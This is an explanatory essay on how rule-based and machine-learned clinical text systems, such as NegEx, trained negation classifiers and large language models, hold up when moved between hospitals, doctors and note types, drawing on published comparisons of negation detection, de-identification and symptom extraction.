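# How hand-written and learned constraints hold up under distribution shift, judged from clinical text systems

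## What rules, trained models and distribution shift are

Clinical notes are the free text in which doctors and nurses record symptoms, findings, diagnoses and plans. For more than twenty years, hospitals and researchers have used software to process these notes, for example to find patients with a given disease or to remove names before the notes go to a research team. In a rule-based system, people write the word lists, patterns and conditions that determine each decision. A learned system, which can be anything from a small classifier to a large language model, makes decisions using numerical parameters that a training procedure has fitted to examples. Both kinds tend to do well on notes like those their developers worked with, and often do worse on notes from another hospital or ward. Such a difference between the data used to build a system and the data it processes in use is called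 distribution shift.

Whether rules or trained models hold up better under distribution shift matters outside medicine too. Someone who wants to limit what an AI system does can write the limit as a legible constraint, which other people can read, check and edit, or train the system on examples of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. Either way, conditions change after release, and the limit has to work on cases its makers never saw.

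Clinical text is a good place to study distribution shift because privacy rules force hospitals to share finished systems instead of data. Laparra, Bethard and Miller (2020), in *Rethinking domain adaptation for machine learning over clinical language*, point out that most hospitals cannot send their notes to one another, so the receiving site often gets only a trained model. Researchers have also built both rule-based and learned systems for the same tasks. One systematic review, *Natural Language Processing of Clinical Notes on Chronic Diseases*, counted 24 papers that compared rules with machine learning, though the rules typically served as the baseline for a new learned method, which gives researchers little reason to refine them. Both kinds of system are still in use. *A Case Demonstration of the Open Health Natural Language Processing Toolkit* (2024) reported no clear evidence that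 statistical methods outperform ConText, a widely used set of rules, at judging the context of a medical term.

### NegEx on one sentence

ConText grew out of an older program, NegEx, which handles negation. Doctors record many findings and diseases that the patient does not have. *Evaluation of Negation Phrases in Narrative Clinical Reports* (Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues, 2001) found that between 39% and 83% of the clinical observations in 42,160 reports from the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center were marked absent, depending on the type of report. A plain search for "pneumonia" would therefore return many patients without it.

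*A Simple Algorithm for Identifying Negated Findings and Diseases in Discharge Summaries* (Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues, 2001) describes the original NegEx. The program handles a sentence such as "Patient denies fever or cough but reports chest pain" (an invented example) in four steps.

1. It takes the sentence with the medical terms already marked. A separate matching program has compared the text with a large catalogue of medical vocabulary, the Unified Medical Language System, and found "fever", "cough" and "chest pain".
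2. It searches for a cue from a list of phrases such as "no", "denies", "without" and "no evidence of". A separate list holds look-alikes, such as "gram negative" and "not certain whether", which contain a negative word but do not deny a finding. These do not count as cues.
3. It works out the scope of the cue. Most cues reach forward: a term is in scope if no more than five words or medical terms stand between it and the cue. A few, such as "unlikely", reach backward in the same way.
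4. It marks every term in scope as absent and leaves the rest alone.

"Fever" and "cough" correctly come out as absent. "Chest pain" wrongly does too, because exactly five items (fever, or, cough, but, reports) separate it from "denies", which puts it just inside the window. Later versions handle such sentences by adding a list of words that end the scope. *ConText* (Chapman, Chu and Dowling, 2007) gives "but", "however" and "although" among its examples. Once "but" is on the list, the scope of "denies" stops before "reports chest pain", so "chest pain" no longer comes out as absent.

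Anyone who can read the list can see why the error happened, and the fix is a single word. But a person can also read a bad rule and approve it. The Pittsburgh group put "versus" on its cue list after studying about 1,500 discharge summaries. In the test, that cue marked 16 terms as negated and was wrong every time, because "pneumonia versus bronchitis" expresses doubt about which disease the patient has and denies neither. Some cases can't be handled by a list at all. "This is not an infection" and "This is not the source of the infection" both have "not" a few words before "infection", but only the first denies an infection.

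### A trained classifier on the same sentence

Wu, Miller and colleagues (2014), in *Negation's Not Solved*, built a learned system for the same task. For each medical term, it records many yes-or-no facts about the surrounding text, such as whether "no" is among the five preceding words, whether "without" is exactly four words before the term, and how the term connects grammatically to a negative word. A linear support vector machine, a standard method for sorting items into two classes, gives each fact a weight and adds up the weights of the facts that are true. It marks the term as absent if the total is above zero and present if it is below.

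With invented weights, the sentence about chest pain would go like this:

| Fact about the term | Weight | fever | cough | chest pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "denies" among the 5 preceding words | +1.6 | yes | yes | no |
| "denies" among the 10 preceding words | +0.9 | yes | yes | yes |
| "but" among the 3 preceding words | −0.8 | no | no | yes |
| "reports" directly before | −1.2 | no | no | yes |
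| Starting value | −1.0 | | | |
| **Total** | | **+1.5** | **+1.5** | **−2.1** |

The model classifies all three terms correctly without anyone having to anticipate the word "but". Annotators mark each term in a set of notes as negated or not, and training picks the weights that best separate the two groups.

A word that rarely appears in the annotators' notes therefore gets little weight. The SHARP corpus, one of the four collections that Wu and colleagues used, consists of radiology reports and breast cancer notes, and in the cancer notes only one patient "denies" anything (smoking). When they ranked the facts by how strongly each went with negation, "denies" among the ten preceding words came 22nd in another collection, i2b2, which is mostly discharge summaries, but 1,195th in SHARP. If both "denies" weights in the table were zero, "fever" would score −1.0 and the model would label the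 fever as present.

Rules and trained models are more alike than their names suggest. Wu and colleagues gave their classifier a cue list drawn up by experts and twelve hand-written grammatical patterns, while the phrases in NegEx's rules came from reading the paperwork of two particular intensive care units. Both systems reflect the habits of the data they were built from, but they store those habits in different forms, which affects who can inspect and change them.

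### Requirement and detector

A constraint such as "no patient name may leave the hospital" has two parts. The requirement is what must or must not happen. The detector is the procedure that decides whether the requirement applies to a case, for example whether the word "White" in a given line is a name.

De-identification, the removal of names, dates, numbers and other identifiers from medical records, can be done with hand-written rules or trained models. In the United States the requirement comes from HIPAA, a privacy law whose "Safe Harbor" method lists 18 kinds of identifier to remove. *Evaluating current automatic de-identification methods with Veteran's health administration clinical documents* (Ferrández, South and colleagues, 2012) tested five tools on the notes of one health system. All five had the same requirement, but three detected identifiers with rules, using dictionaries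 and text patterns, and two used trained models.

Even a short requirement can need a complicated detector. Safe Harbor treats an age of ninety or more as an identifier. In *Protected Health Information filter (Philter)*, Norgeot, Muenzen and colleagues (2020) describe a rule for this in their mainly rule-based tool, which treats a number next to "age" or "years old" as an age and removes it if it is ninety or higher. That rule alone would miss "turned 93 in March", so another part of the program has to catch it. Names are harder to detect. The group found 16,095 names in census and Social Security lists that are also medical terms or common English words, so the tool has to remove "John White" but keep "White fluid".

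When notes change, the requirement usually stays the same and the detector starts to miss things. Reading the requirement alone doesn't reveal those misses. A person can, at least in principle, also read a rule-based detector, but not a learned one. A plain-English instruction to a large language model, such as "remove all patient names", is a requirement with a learned detector, since the model's parameters do the detecting.

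### What changes when a system moves

Let X be what a system receives, such as the sentence around a medical term, and Y the correct answer, such as "absent" or "present". A shift is any change in the joint distribution of X and Y, and it helps to sort shifts by which part of that distribution has changed.

New vocabulary and new note formats change X. If the right answer for any given sentence stays the same, this is called covariate shift. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) gives the example of a model trained on younger patients and then used on older ones. In the Pittsburgh reports, "denies" triggered 21% of negations in emergency notes, 4.9% in discharge summaries and none in radiology, where the radiologist has no conversation to report. "No evidence" triggered 3% in emergency notes and 26.7% in chest X-ray reports. These figures count only negations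 found by the program's 66 phrases, so they miss any local expression not on the list.

A new patient mix can also change how common each answer is. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) defines prior probability shift as a change in the proportions of the classes while the cases within each class look the same, as when a disease becomes more common. The share of medical terms that doctors had negated ranged from 4.2% to 21.2% across the portions of the data that Wu and colleagues used. A learned system that outputs probabilities has an advantage under this kind of shift, because Bayes' rule can correct its outputs without retraining if the new proportions are known. NegEx outputs only a yes or a no, so it has no probability to correct.

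The definition of the correct answer can also change, which is called concept shift. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) mentions a pattern on chest X-rays that doctors might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. In text, the cause is often an annotation manual. Wu and colleagues compared four collections, and only i2b2 counts "afebrile", meaning without fever, as a negated finding, because the other three require a separate negative word. Norgeot and colleagues changed the official answers of a public test set for their own evaluation. They relabelled seasons, days of the week and country names from "identifier" to "safe", since HIPAA does not protect them, so flagging "winter" became an error.

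Careful development at the original site cannot protect a system against this last kind of shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) states that no inductive model can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and labels, and that coping with them requires a later round of learning with new information. With a rule list, too, somebody has to notice that the definition has changed and edit the list. The edit may be quick, but the change is no easier to notice than it is with a learned system.

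Moving a system from one hospital to another seldom causes only one type of shift. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* states that joint shifts, in which the inputs and the correct answers change together, are more common than not in healthcare.

### Recall, precision and the F-scores

Suppose a batch of notes contains 50 patient names. A de-identification tool flags 60 words, and 45 of them are names. Recall is the share of true cases that the tool catches, here 45 of 50, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true, here 45 of 60, or 75%.

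F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which comes to 82% here. F2 gives recall more weight, using 5 × precision × recall ÷ (4 × precision + recall), and comes to 87%. With precision at 90% and recall at 75% instead, F1 stays at 82% but F2 falls to 78%. People who work on de-identification tend to prefer F2 because a missed name may expose a patient, while needlessly deleting a word only loses information. Ferrández and colleagues set their own threshold for names and social security numbers at 95% recall and 80% precision, and said that no accepted objective standard existed.

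In negation detection, the "true cases" are the terms the doctor denied. Before NegEx, the Pittsburgh group used a cruder program that marked everything from a cue to the end of the sentence as absent, with 88.3% recall and 68.4% precision. NegEx, with its longer phrase list and five-word window, had 77.8% recall and 84.5% precision. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether it is worse to miss a denied term or to mark a term as denied when it wasn't.

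These scores can also fall because negated terms are rarer, even if the detector's error rates stay the same. Suppose a detector marks 90% of negated terms and wrongly marks 2% of the others. If 212 of 1,000 terms are negated, it makes about 191 correct marks and 16 wrong ones, for a precision of 92%. If only 42 are negated, it makes about 38 correct marks and 19 wrong ones, so precision drops to about 66% and F1 falls from 91% to 76%.

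### What "transfers better" can mean

Ferrández and colleagues wrote that learned de-identification methods typically generalize better than rule-based ones. Norgeot and colleagues wrote that rule-based systems are "inherently predictable" and that statistical systems perform less predictably on new data. Both claims could be true, because "transfers better" can mean at least three things.

It can mean a smaller transfer drop, which is the home score (performance on the data source the system was built for) minus the away score (performance on another source). It can mean a higher away score out of the box, that is, with no local changes. Or it can mean a higher score at the new site after the same amount of local repair, where repair means editing the rules or, for a learned system, labelling local notes and retraining. Here are two invented systems, with F1 scores:

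| | Home score | Away score, out of the box | Transfer drop | Away score after 10 hours' repair | Away score after 100 hours' repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 85 | 78 | 7 | 84 | 86 |
| Learned | 95 | 80 | 15 | 82 | 92 |

The rule-based system has the smaller drop, but the learned system is better if installed without changes. The rules are ahead after ten hours of work, and the learned system is ahead again after a hundred. Which system looks better therefore depends on which of these columns a paper reports.

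The transfer drop is the easiest figure to misread. A useless system that scores 40 everywhere has a drop of zero, and a large drop may only mean that the new notes are harder. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023) illustrate the second problem with a toy example in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*. A model scores 90 at home and 75 on each of two other sources, a drop of 15 both times. A model trained on the first source scores 80 there, only 5 points more than the transferred model. A model trained on the second scores 70 there, 5 points less than the transferred model. Calderon and colleagues therefore propose a second measure, the target drop, which compares the transferred model's score with that of a model trained on the new source. Measuring it requires labelled examples from the new site, which hospitals often lack.

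The ranking of models does reverse under distribution shift in practice. Calderon and colleagues measured more than 14,000 shifts on non-medical text with 21 models of the time. Models retrained on a task's own examples did best on the kind of text they were trained on, but large language models that saw only a few examples in their prompt often beat them on other kinds of text.

Equal repair effort is hard to define for rules and trained models, because editing phrases and labelling notes are different kinds of work. Rules need little or no labelled data, and a single edit can improve them substantially. The Pittsburgh group estimated that removing "versus" from NegEx's cue list would have raised its precision from 84.5% to 89%. Laparra and colleagues, who maintain a widely used clinical text system, describe users who find a missed case and ask how to add it. The answer amounts to "Machine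 learning doesn't work that way." To retrain the model, those users would need enough notes labelled by people with both linguistic and medical training.

Which meaning matters depends on the hospital. A hospital with staff to repair the tool can look at the score after repair, while one that will install it and leave it alone should look at the away score. But a hospital that never labels its own notes cannot measure its away score and has only the published home score. A small, consistent transfer drop is very useful to that hospital, because without one the published score is a poor guide to how many names the tool misses.

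## Comparisons on extracting facts from notes

Extraction software turns the text of a note into facts that a database can store, for example that a patient has a cough, has no fever or lives alone. Researchers have compared rules with trained models on this task for more than a decade, but most tested both on notes from a single source. Only a few tested both on unfamiliar notes, and the most detailed of those comparisons concerns negation.

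### NegEx and a trained classifier on four collections

Wu and colleagues disputed the view, common in the field by the early 2010s, that negation detection was a solved problem. Several published systems had F1 scores above 90, but Wu and colleagues suspected that the scores were high because developers had tested their systems on notes much like the ones they built them from. To check, they combined four collections in which annotators had marked medical terms and recorded whether each one was negated.

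| Collection | Text | Terms in the test portion | Negated terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHARP | Radiology notes from the Mayo Clinic and breast cancer notes from Group Health in Seattle | 1,154 | 48 |
| i2b2 | Mostly discharge summaries, from two Boston hospital groups and from Pittsburgh | 18,550 | 3,609 |
| MiPACQ | Mayo Clinic notes, questions asked by doctors, and articles from an online medical encyclopedia | 1,721 | 158 |
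| NegEx test set | Hand-picked sentences from 120 Pittsburgh reports of six types | 2,371 | 491 |

The researchers gave every system the correct list of medical terms, so each system only had to decide which ones the writer had negated. For the rules, they took an existing implementation of NegEx and did not edit it. They trained the classifier several times, on each collection alone and on combinations. These are the F1 scores:

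| System | SHARP | i2b2 | MiPACQ | NegEx test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegEx rules, unedited | 62.3 | 82.1 | 71.3 | 95.3 |
| Classifier trained on SHARP | 93.5 | 80.7 | 61.2 | 87.3 |
| Classifier trained on i2b2 | 74.7 | 93.6 | 71.9 | 95.4 |
| Classifier trained on MiPACQ | 72.9 | 82.6 | 73.6 | 59.3 |
| Classifier trained on the NegEx test set | 58.6 | 81.1 | 70.6 | – |
| Classifier trained on the three other collections | 79.0 | 83.9 | 69.1 | 69.9 |
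| Classifier trained on all four collections | 89.7 | 92.6 | 75.3 | – |

NegEx scored 95.3 on its own test set (the last column), which consists of Pittsburgh reports similar in mix to the 120 others its developers had worked from. It scored 13 to 33 points lower on the other collections. The classifier trained on i2b2 scored 93.6 on i2b2, 19 points lower on SHARP and 22 points lower on MiPACQ. It matched NegEx on the NegEx test set, but i2b2 includes notes from Pittsburgh, so that test set was not entirely unlike its training data.

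### The two systems away from home

On SHARP, the rules scored 62 and a classifier trained on other SHARP notes scored 93.5, but nobody had adjusted the rules to SHARP. A fairer comparison uses the collections that were new to both systems, which are SHARP and MiPACQ for NegEx and the i2b2 classifier.

| | NegEx rules | Classifier trained on i2b2 |
|---|---|---|
| Home score | 95.3 | 93.6 |
| Away score on SHARP | 62.3 | 74.7 |
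| Away score on MiPACQ | 71.3 | 71.9 |
| Transfer drop on SHARP | 33.0 | 18.9 |
| Transfer drop on MiPACQ | 24.0 | 21.7 |

The classifier is ahead of NegEx on every line except the home score, but neither away difference is statistically significant. Wu and colleagues sorted the systems in each column into bands whose members do not differ at the 5% level, and NegEx and the i2b2 classifier share a band on both collections. Even a 12-point gap on SHARP is uncertain because the test portion has only 22 documents and 48 negated terms, so a single missed negation lowers recall by two points.

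The table also allows a second matched comparison, in which both systems come from the same hospital. Like the NegEx rules, the classifier trained on the NegEx test set was developed only on Pittsburgh sentences. It scored slightly below the rules on all three other collections: 58.6 against 62.3, 81.1 against 82.1, and 70.6 against 71.3. Only the one-point gap on i2b2 is significant, because i2b2 has by far the largest test portion.

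The classifier trained on i2b2 notes did somewhat better than the rules, and the one trained on Pittsburgh notes did somewhat worse. The amount of training data probably doesn't explain the difference. When the researchers trained on random fractions of the i2b2 data, scores on SHARP and MiPACQ stopped improving at around 20%, which contains about 500 negated terms, roughly as many as the whole NegEx test set. The i2b2 notes come from three institutions, and that variety may have helped, but the experiment did not isolate its effect.

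Learned systems have one practical advantage: pooling data from several places takes little extra work. A classifier trained on the three other collections beat NegEx by 17 points on SHARP and by 2 on i2b2, both significant differences. On MiPACQ it scored 2 points lower than NegEx, which is not significant. On the NegEx test set, adding SHARP and MiPACQ to the i2b2 training data lowered the score from 95.4 to 69.9. A hospital with no labelled notes of its own could not have known whether to install the pooled classifier or the one trained on i2b2 alone.

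*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Clinical Negation Detection* (Miller, Bethard and colleagues, 2017) repeated the learned half of this experiment with the same classifier, testing it on the larger training portions of the unfamiliar collections to get steadier estimates. The i2b2 classifier scored 0.93 on i2b2 notes, 0.65 on the same SHARP collection, 0.64 on MiPACQ and 0.59 on a further set of SHARP notes. These are drops of 28 to 34 points, compared with 19 and 22 in the 2014 paper. The 2017 study did not run NegEx on these larger portions, so the two studies can't be combined into one ranking. But the 74.7 on SHARP, which gave the classifier its visible lead over the rules, was based on 48 negated terms and did not hold up on the larger sample.

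### What local notes add

Labelled notes from the new site made a bigger difference on SHARP than the choice between rules and learning. A classifier trained on 140 SHARP documents scored 93.5 on the 22 held back for testing. The best classifier trained without SHARP notes scored 79.0.

Local training hardly helped on MiPACQ. The classifier trained on MiPACQ's own documents scored 73.6, only 1.7 points above the i2b2 classifier and 2.3 above the unedited rules. MiPACQ is hard, perhaps because it mixes clinical notes with encyclopedia articles and doctors' questions. The target drop, which compares a system with a locally trained model, is meant to detect when a dataset is hard even for the local model. NegEx had large transfer drops on both datasets, 33 points on SHARP and 24 on MiPACQ, but its target drops were 31 and 2. On SHARP the rules were missing something that a trained model could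 learn from local notes, while on MiPACQ no system did well.

More data from other collections was a poor substitute for local data. The i2b2 classifier kept improving on i2b2 notes up to the last 10% of its training data, well after its scores on other collections had flattened. Adding the i2b2 data to SHARP's own training notes gave 90.9 on SHARP, below the 93.5 from SHARP notes alone, while adding MiPACQ gave 94.6. Wu and colleagues also tried a method that gives the classifier one set of weights shared by all collections and another set for each collection. It reached 97.9 on SHARP, which was not significantly better than plain local training.

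Miller and colleagues tested ways to adapt a classifier to a new hospital without local labels, using the unlabelled notes that hospitals have in large numbers. In one technique, called bootstrapping, the classifier labels some of the new hospital's notes, and the researchers add the labels it is most confident about to the training data. Another finds words used similarly in both places and uses them to work out the role of words that occur in only one. Four techniques raised the average score on notes from other sources from 0.71 to 0.74, and none was reliably the best. A simpler method, penalizing large weights more heavily, helped when the classifier was trained on i2b2 but lowered a MiPACQ classifier's score on SHARP from 0.73 to 0.59. Choosing the right technique would have required labelled local notes.

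The experiments leave out the rule-based counterpart, NegEx with its lists edited for SHARP. Every NegEx score in the table comes from the unmodified system. The comparison therefore covers two meanings of "transfers better", the transfer drop and the away score, but not the third, performance after equal repair. Wu and colleagues conclude that both kinds of system need local work, with labelled notes for the classifier and a development set plus experts for the rules.

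### Shared ingredients and different definitions

The classifier also relied heavily on its hand-written inputs. When the researchers ranked all inputs by how strongly each was associated with negation across the four collections, a grammatical pattern from an earlier rule-based system came first, and the presence of "no" among the five preceding words came second. NegEx and the classifier used much of the same evidence. A programmer decided how much each piece counted in NegEx, whereas the classifier learned this in training and could also use thousands of minor cues that nobody would write down.

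The result may not extend to systems that have to learn every cue from data. These may lose more performance under distribution shift than a learned system that starts from expert cues, and the paper doesn't test a classifier without the hand-written inputs.

The four collections also defined their terms differently, so some of the lost points are disagreements about the right answer. Only the i2b2 annotators counted single-word negatives such as "afebrile" and "NAD" (no acute distress), which make up 299 of 3,609 negated terms (8.3%), with "afebrile" alone accounting for 124. A program that looks for a separate negative word misses them.

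The annotators also differed in which words they marked as terms. In i2b2 and the NegEx test set they marked medical problems and findings, while in SHARP and MiPACQ they also marked body parts, medications and procedures. NegEx was designed for findings and diseases. Given "no mass in the left breast" (an invented example), it would correctly mark "mass" as absent, but it would also mark "left breast" as absent if the breast is on its list of terms, because only three words separate it from "no". Such errors may explain part of the 62.3 on SHARP. They would come mostly from applying NegEx to terms it wasn't designed for, and would be weak evidence of how well it recognizes negation.

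To find out how much such differences mattered, Wu and colleagues broke the scores down by term length and type, but neither explained the pattern. For instance, SHARP and MiPACQ have similar annotation manuals, yet classifiers trained on them performed differently on the same types of term.

### Neural networks after 2018

The 2014 classifier learned only from its training notes. Later systems start from a neural network already trained on a very large amount of ordinary text. Developers then adjust the network on a small labelled set. BERT, which Google released in 2018, was the best-known network of this kind. One might expect such a model to recognize "denies" even if no local annotator had labelled it.

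Khandelwal and Sawant (2019), in *NegBERT*, fine-tuned BERT to find negative words and the stretch of text that each one affects, using biomedical papers, Sherlock Holmes stories and product reviews. When trained and tested on the same kind of text, NegBERT had F1 scores between 91 and 96 for the affected stretch and beat earlier systems on all three sources. They also tested each model on the sources it had not seen. *Improving negation detection with negation-focused pre-training* (2022) describes the models as transferring poorly because people express negation differently in different kinds of text. Pretraining raised scores on the kind of text a model was trained on but did not solve the problem that Wu's group had described.

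Some of the failures involved very simple sentences. *Text Mining of Adverse Events in Clinical Trials* examines the mistakes of a BERT classifier trained to find harmful events in trial reports. From "no chest pain or dyspnea", the classifier listed both conditions as adverse events. It also reported two conditions from "no pleural effusion disorder or pneumothorax and history of smoking". NegEx would get all four conditions right, since no more than four words separate any of them from the "no" before it. But NegEx could make a different mistake on the second example. If its term list contains "history of smoking" as a single entry, only four items separate that entry from "no", and the program would report that the patient had no history of smoking.

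A radiology group compared rule-based systems with trained networks in *Deep Learning Approach for Negation and Speculation Detection*. NegEx and NegBio, a later rule-based program that uses grammatical structure, process one sentence at a time, so they miss anything that depends on the sentence before. The group found that rewriting the rules could not remove this limit. Networks trained on the group's own reports did better on such passages. But the group judged both the rule-based NegBio and the trained network NegBERT unsuitable for use without further training or modelling. *Negation detection in Dutch clinical texts* (2022) also found that neural models scored higher than rules on precision, recall and F1, but it tested them only on one hospital's notes, so it does not show whether the advantage transfers.

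### From one physician to another

Large language models changed the comparison because they can work from an instruction alone, so their users may not need any labelled notes. Whatever these models know about medical phrasing comes from far more text than one hospital could supply. If broad exposure protects against distribution shift, they should benefit from it.

Kaster, Hillis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of rule- and large language model-based phenotype extraction from clinical notes*, tested how well extraction holds up under a very small shift, a change of author. They built four pipelines, one with rules and three with language models, to extract signs of neurofibromatosis type 1, a rare genetic disease that affects several organ systems, from clinic notes. They refined all four on notes by a single specialist, then ran them unchanged on notes by a second specialist in the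 same disease. After measuring the loss in performance, they refined the pipelines again to fit the second doctor's vocabulary.

Without refinement, the rule-based pipeline lost 8.8% in the move, and the language models lost between 4.4% and 5.1%. With refinement, the rule-based pipeline had higher F1 scores than the language models on both doctors' notes.

Both findings fit how the two kinds of system store knowledge. A phrase list covers the expressions its developers have seen, but a second doctor uses others. Once someone adds those, the list is complete again for two doctors writing about one disease. A language model already handles most of the second doctor's phrases, but developers have fewer ways to correct its remaining errors.

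The rules started from a higher score, so their larger drop does not mean they did worse than the language models on the second doctor's notes. Suppose the rules had scored 90 and a language model 85 on the first doctor's notes (both invented figures). Losses of 8.8% and 4.4% would leave them at about 82 and 81. A clinic's choice between them depends on whether anyone will do the second round of refinement. Kaster and colleagues present the result as a trade-off between the accuracy of rules and the portability and ease of setting up language models.

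The experiment covers two doctors and one disease. It doesn't test a change of hospital, where templates, abbreviations and patients would also change.

### From Minnesota to the Mayo Clinic

A test with a larger shift came out differently. Thakkar, Silverman and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative analysis of large language models versus traditional information extraction methods*, looked for 14 symptoms of COVID-19 and long COVID in clinical notes. Their rule-based system was BioMedICUS, which the University of Minnesota developed and which matches text against the Unified Medical Language System. The learned systems were two of Meta's open models, LLaMA2-13B from 2023 and LLaMA3-8B from 2024. The researchers trained them on labelled Minnesota notes from 351 patients, adjusting mainly the last layer of each network. They then tested all three systems on other Minnesota notes and on 148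 notes from the Mayo Clinic. These are the average F1 scores for symptoms that the patient had:

| System | Minnesota notes (home) | Mayo notes (away) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMedICUS (rules) | 0.70 | 0.75 | +0.05 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 0.66 | 0.53 | −0.13 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.62 | 0.68 | +0.06 |

The rules scored highest on both the Minnesota and Mayo notes. Two of the three systems, the rules and LLaMA3, scored higher after the move to the Mayo notes, with LLaMA3 gaining slightly more, so the Mayo notes were probably easier in some respects. The Minnesota notes cover long COVID, whose symptoms are vaguer and linger for months, and the human annotators there had an agreement score of only 0.68, where 1 is perfect.

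LLaMA2's performance did collapse. The averages seem to give equal weight to notes with and without the symptom, because a system that never reports a symptom scores about 0.5 in the detailed results. If so, LLaMA2's 0.53 is barely better than the score of a program that returns nothing. Two models from the same family, trained on the same notes, had scores that moved in opposite directions when tested at the same hospital. A report on how language models transfer would have been misleading if it had used only one of them.

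The researchers also read through individual misses. For fever on the Mayo notes, BioMedICUS missed 28% of the true cases and the language models missed 54%. The rules missed "increase in temperature" because the expression was not in their vocabulary. The models caught that one but missed a patient who "had been sick with fever" before admission. All of the systems missed a temperature of 38 °C printed after the heading "Temp", which can be recognized as a fever only by comparing the number with a threshold. For diarrhea on the Minnesota notes, the rules missed 44% and the models missed 22%. In one of those notes, the writer complained that a laxative was "not doing well" and then mentioned diarrhea, and BioMedICUS applied the "not" to the diarrhea.

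Two features of the study favour the rules. BioMedICUS draws on a vocabulary of more than four million medical concepts that people have compiled over decades, while the models had 351 patients' notes to learn the task from. The models were also small, even for their time, because university policy forbade cloud services and Thakkar and colleagues lacked the computing power for LLaMA's larger versions. The test on outside notes was narrow, with up to 20 Mayo notes from each of ten patients.

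### Comparisons with stronger models, inside one hospital

With stronger models, rules more often came second. The evidence has a weakness, though: these studies seldom moved anything.

*Extracting Social Determinants of Health From Electronic Health Records* (2026), by researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, covers the widest range of models. Social determinants are circumstances such as housing, income, insurance and food supply, which doctors tend to mention in passing. The researchers wrote a rule-based system and compared it with seven OpenAI models, including GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-5, which have since been superseded. On 226 short passages, the rules had a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.68, which works out to an F1 of about 0.80. GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5-mini reached an F1 of 0.89 when the prompt included a few worked examples.

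The test passages came from one hospital group. The researchers drew them from text that matched the rules' own search patterns, so the test excluded any patient whose doctor described homelessness in words the patterns didn't cover. The GPT models used the same patterns as a first filter, so they would never have received that patient's note either. The real recall of both systems is therefore lower than the published figure, by an unknown amount. It would fall further at a hospital where doctors write differently, because the hand-written patterns would still filter the notes first.

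The researchers then combined the two systems by running the best GPT model with three different prompts, pooling the answers and merging them with the rules' output. This gave the highest F1 for the broad categories, 0.92, with a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.90. For the 23 finer subcategories they left the rules out, because the rules' precision on practice examples was only 0.64.

*Locally deployed large language model for real‐world lecanemab eligibility pre‐screening* reports a gap in the same direction. Lecanemab is a drug for early Alzheimer's disease, and doctors have to exclude patients with certain findings, such as past bleeding in the brain. A rule-based program sorted 79.8% of 99 patients correctly into eligible, possibly eligible and not eligible. A pipeline built on a language model sorted 14 percentage points more of them correctly, and it agreed with each of two human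 raters about as closely as the raters agreed with each other. The rules got 20 patients wrong, partly because doctors have many ways of writing that there is no bleeding or stroke. The rules also treated diagnoses under consideration as confirmed, and laboratory reference ranges as the patient's own values.

Rules still did better in some of these comparisons. *Privacy-preserving augmentation of structured telehealth activity data in diabetes patients* reports that rules outperformed language models on two of the tasks of extracting physical activity details from remote-care notes. Mistral, an open model, often reported activities that weren't in the notes. The researchers had tailored the rules to their own programme's notes, and wrote that the poor generalization Kaster's group had found might apply to their rules too.

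Whether a rule list tends to miss facts or raise false alarms depends on how broad its rules are. In the social determinants study, the rules had near-perfect precision and poor recall. BioMedICUS, also rule-based, had higher recall than precision for most symptoms on the Minnesota notes, so false alarms are not limited to language models such as Mistral. Someone who needs to miss as little as possible can build that preference into either a rule list or a language model.

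Extraction usually involves several steps, so the task also affects which system appears to win. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (November 2026) isolates the reading step better than most papers. The researchers compared two checkers that flag contradictions between a radiologist's report and scores from an image classifier, one using a language model and the other NegEx-style rules. Both got the same scores, used the same cut-offs and gave answers in the same form, so they differed only in how they interpreted the words. The researchers warn readers to keep in mind, wherever the language model does better, that another set of rules was used to prepare the reference answers. Its lead therefore partly measures how well it agrees with those rules.

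### Is a prompt a rule?

The language models in these studies received their instructions in plain English. The Mass General Brigham prompt defines each category, then tells the model to extract only information that is current, confirmed and about the patient, leaving out relatives and hypothetical remarks. A nurse could read the prompt, object to it and change it. In that respect it is more legible than NegEx, where the same policy would be spread across several lists of phrases.

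People can read the requirement in such a prompt, but detecting what meets it still depends on a learned model, and Thakkar and colleagues recorded how that can go wrong. Before training LLaMA2 on their notes, they gave it a prompt explaining that "negative symptoms are the symptoms that are explicitly denied or negated". For one note, the model listed chest pain and shortness of breath as positive symptoms, each followed by "denied" in brackets, and then listed both as negative too. In other notes it swapped the categories, marking absent symptoms as present. In a manual review of 100 notes, 77% of the answers had the requested structure, and 38% included symptoms that nobody had asked for. After training, every answer had the requested structure.

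The prompt is clear, and no one could have predicted these errors by reading it, whereas anyone who thought about NegEx's cue list could have foreseen its mistake about "versus". LLaMA2 is a weak model by the standards of 2026, and newer models follow a format far more reliably. But their decisions can still differ from their instructions, and users find out how much by testing.

The effect of an edit is also easier to predict for a word list than for a prompt. Deleting "versus" from NegEx's list can only change the result for sentences that contain "versus", and no experiment is needed to know what the deletion does. But rewording a prompt can change the answer for any sentence. The Mass General Brigham researchers wrote strict, balanced and liberal versions of their instructions. They expected the strict one to raise precision and the liberal one to raise recall, as the words imply, but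 still treated this as a hypothesis to test.

A phrase list stays the same until someone edits it, but the effect of a prompt also depends on the model that runs it. In that study, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini did best on the broad categories and o4-mini did best on the subcategories. If a hospital checks a prompt and then lets its supplier upgrade the model, the detector has changed even though the prompt and the notes have not.

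One reasonable objection to drawing the line here is that large rule-based systems aren't readable in practice either. Nobody has gone through the four million concepts behind BioMedICUS, and the Mass General Brigham group used trained language models to suggest similar phrases for its word lists, then filtered the suggestions. But a person can trace a particular error in such a system to one entry and correct it. This is a weaker property than being able to read the whole system, but it is more than a prompt offers, and it means that repairing rules locally takes little work when there are few errors.

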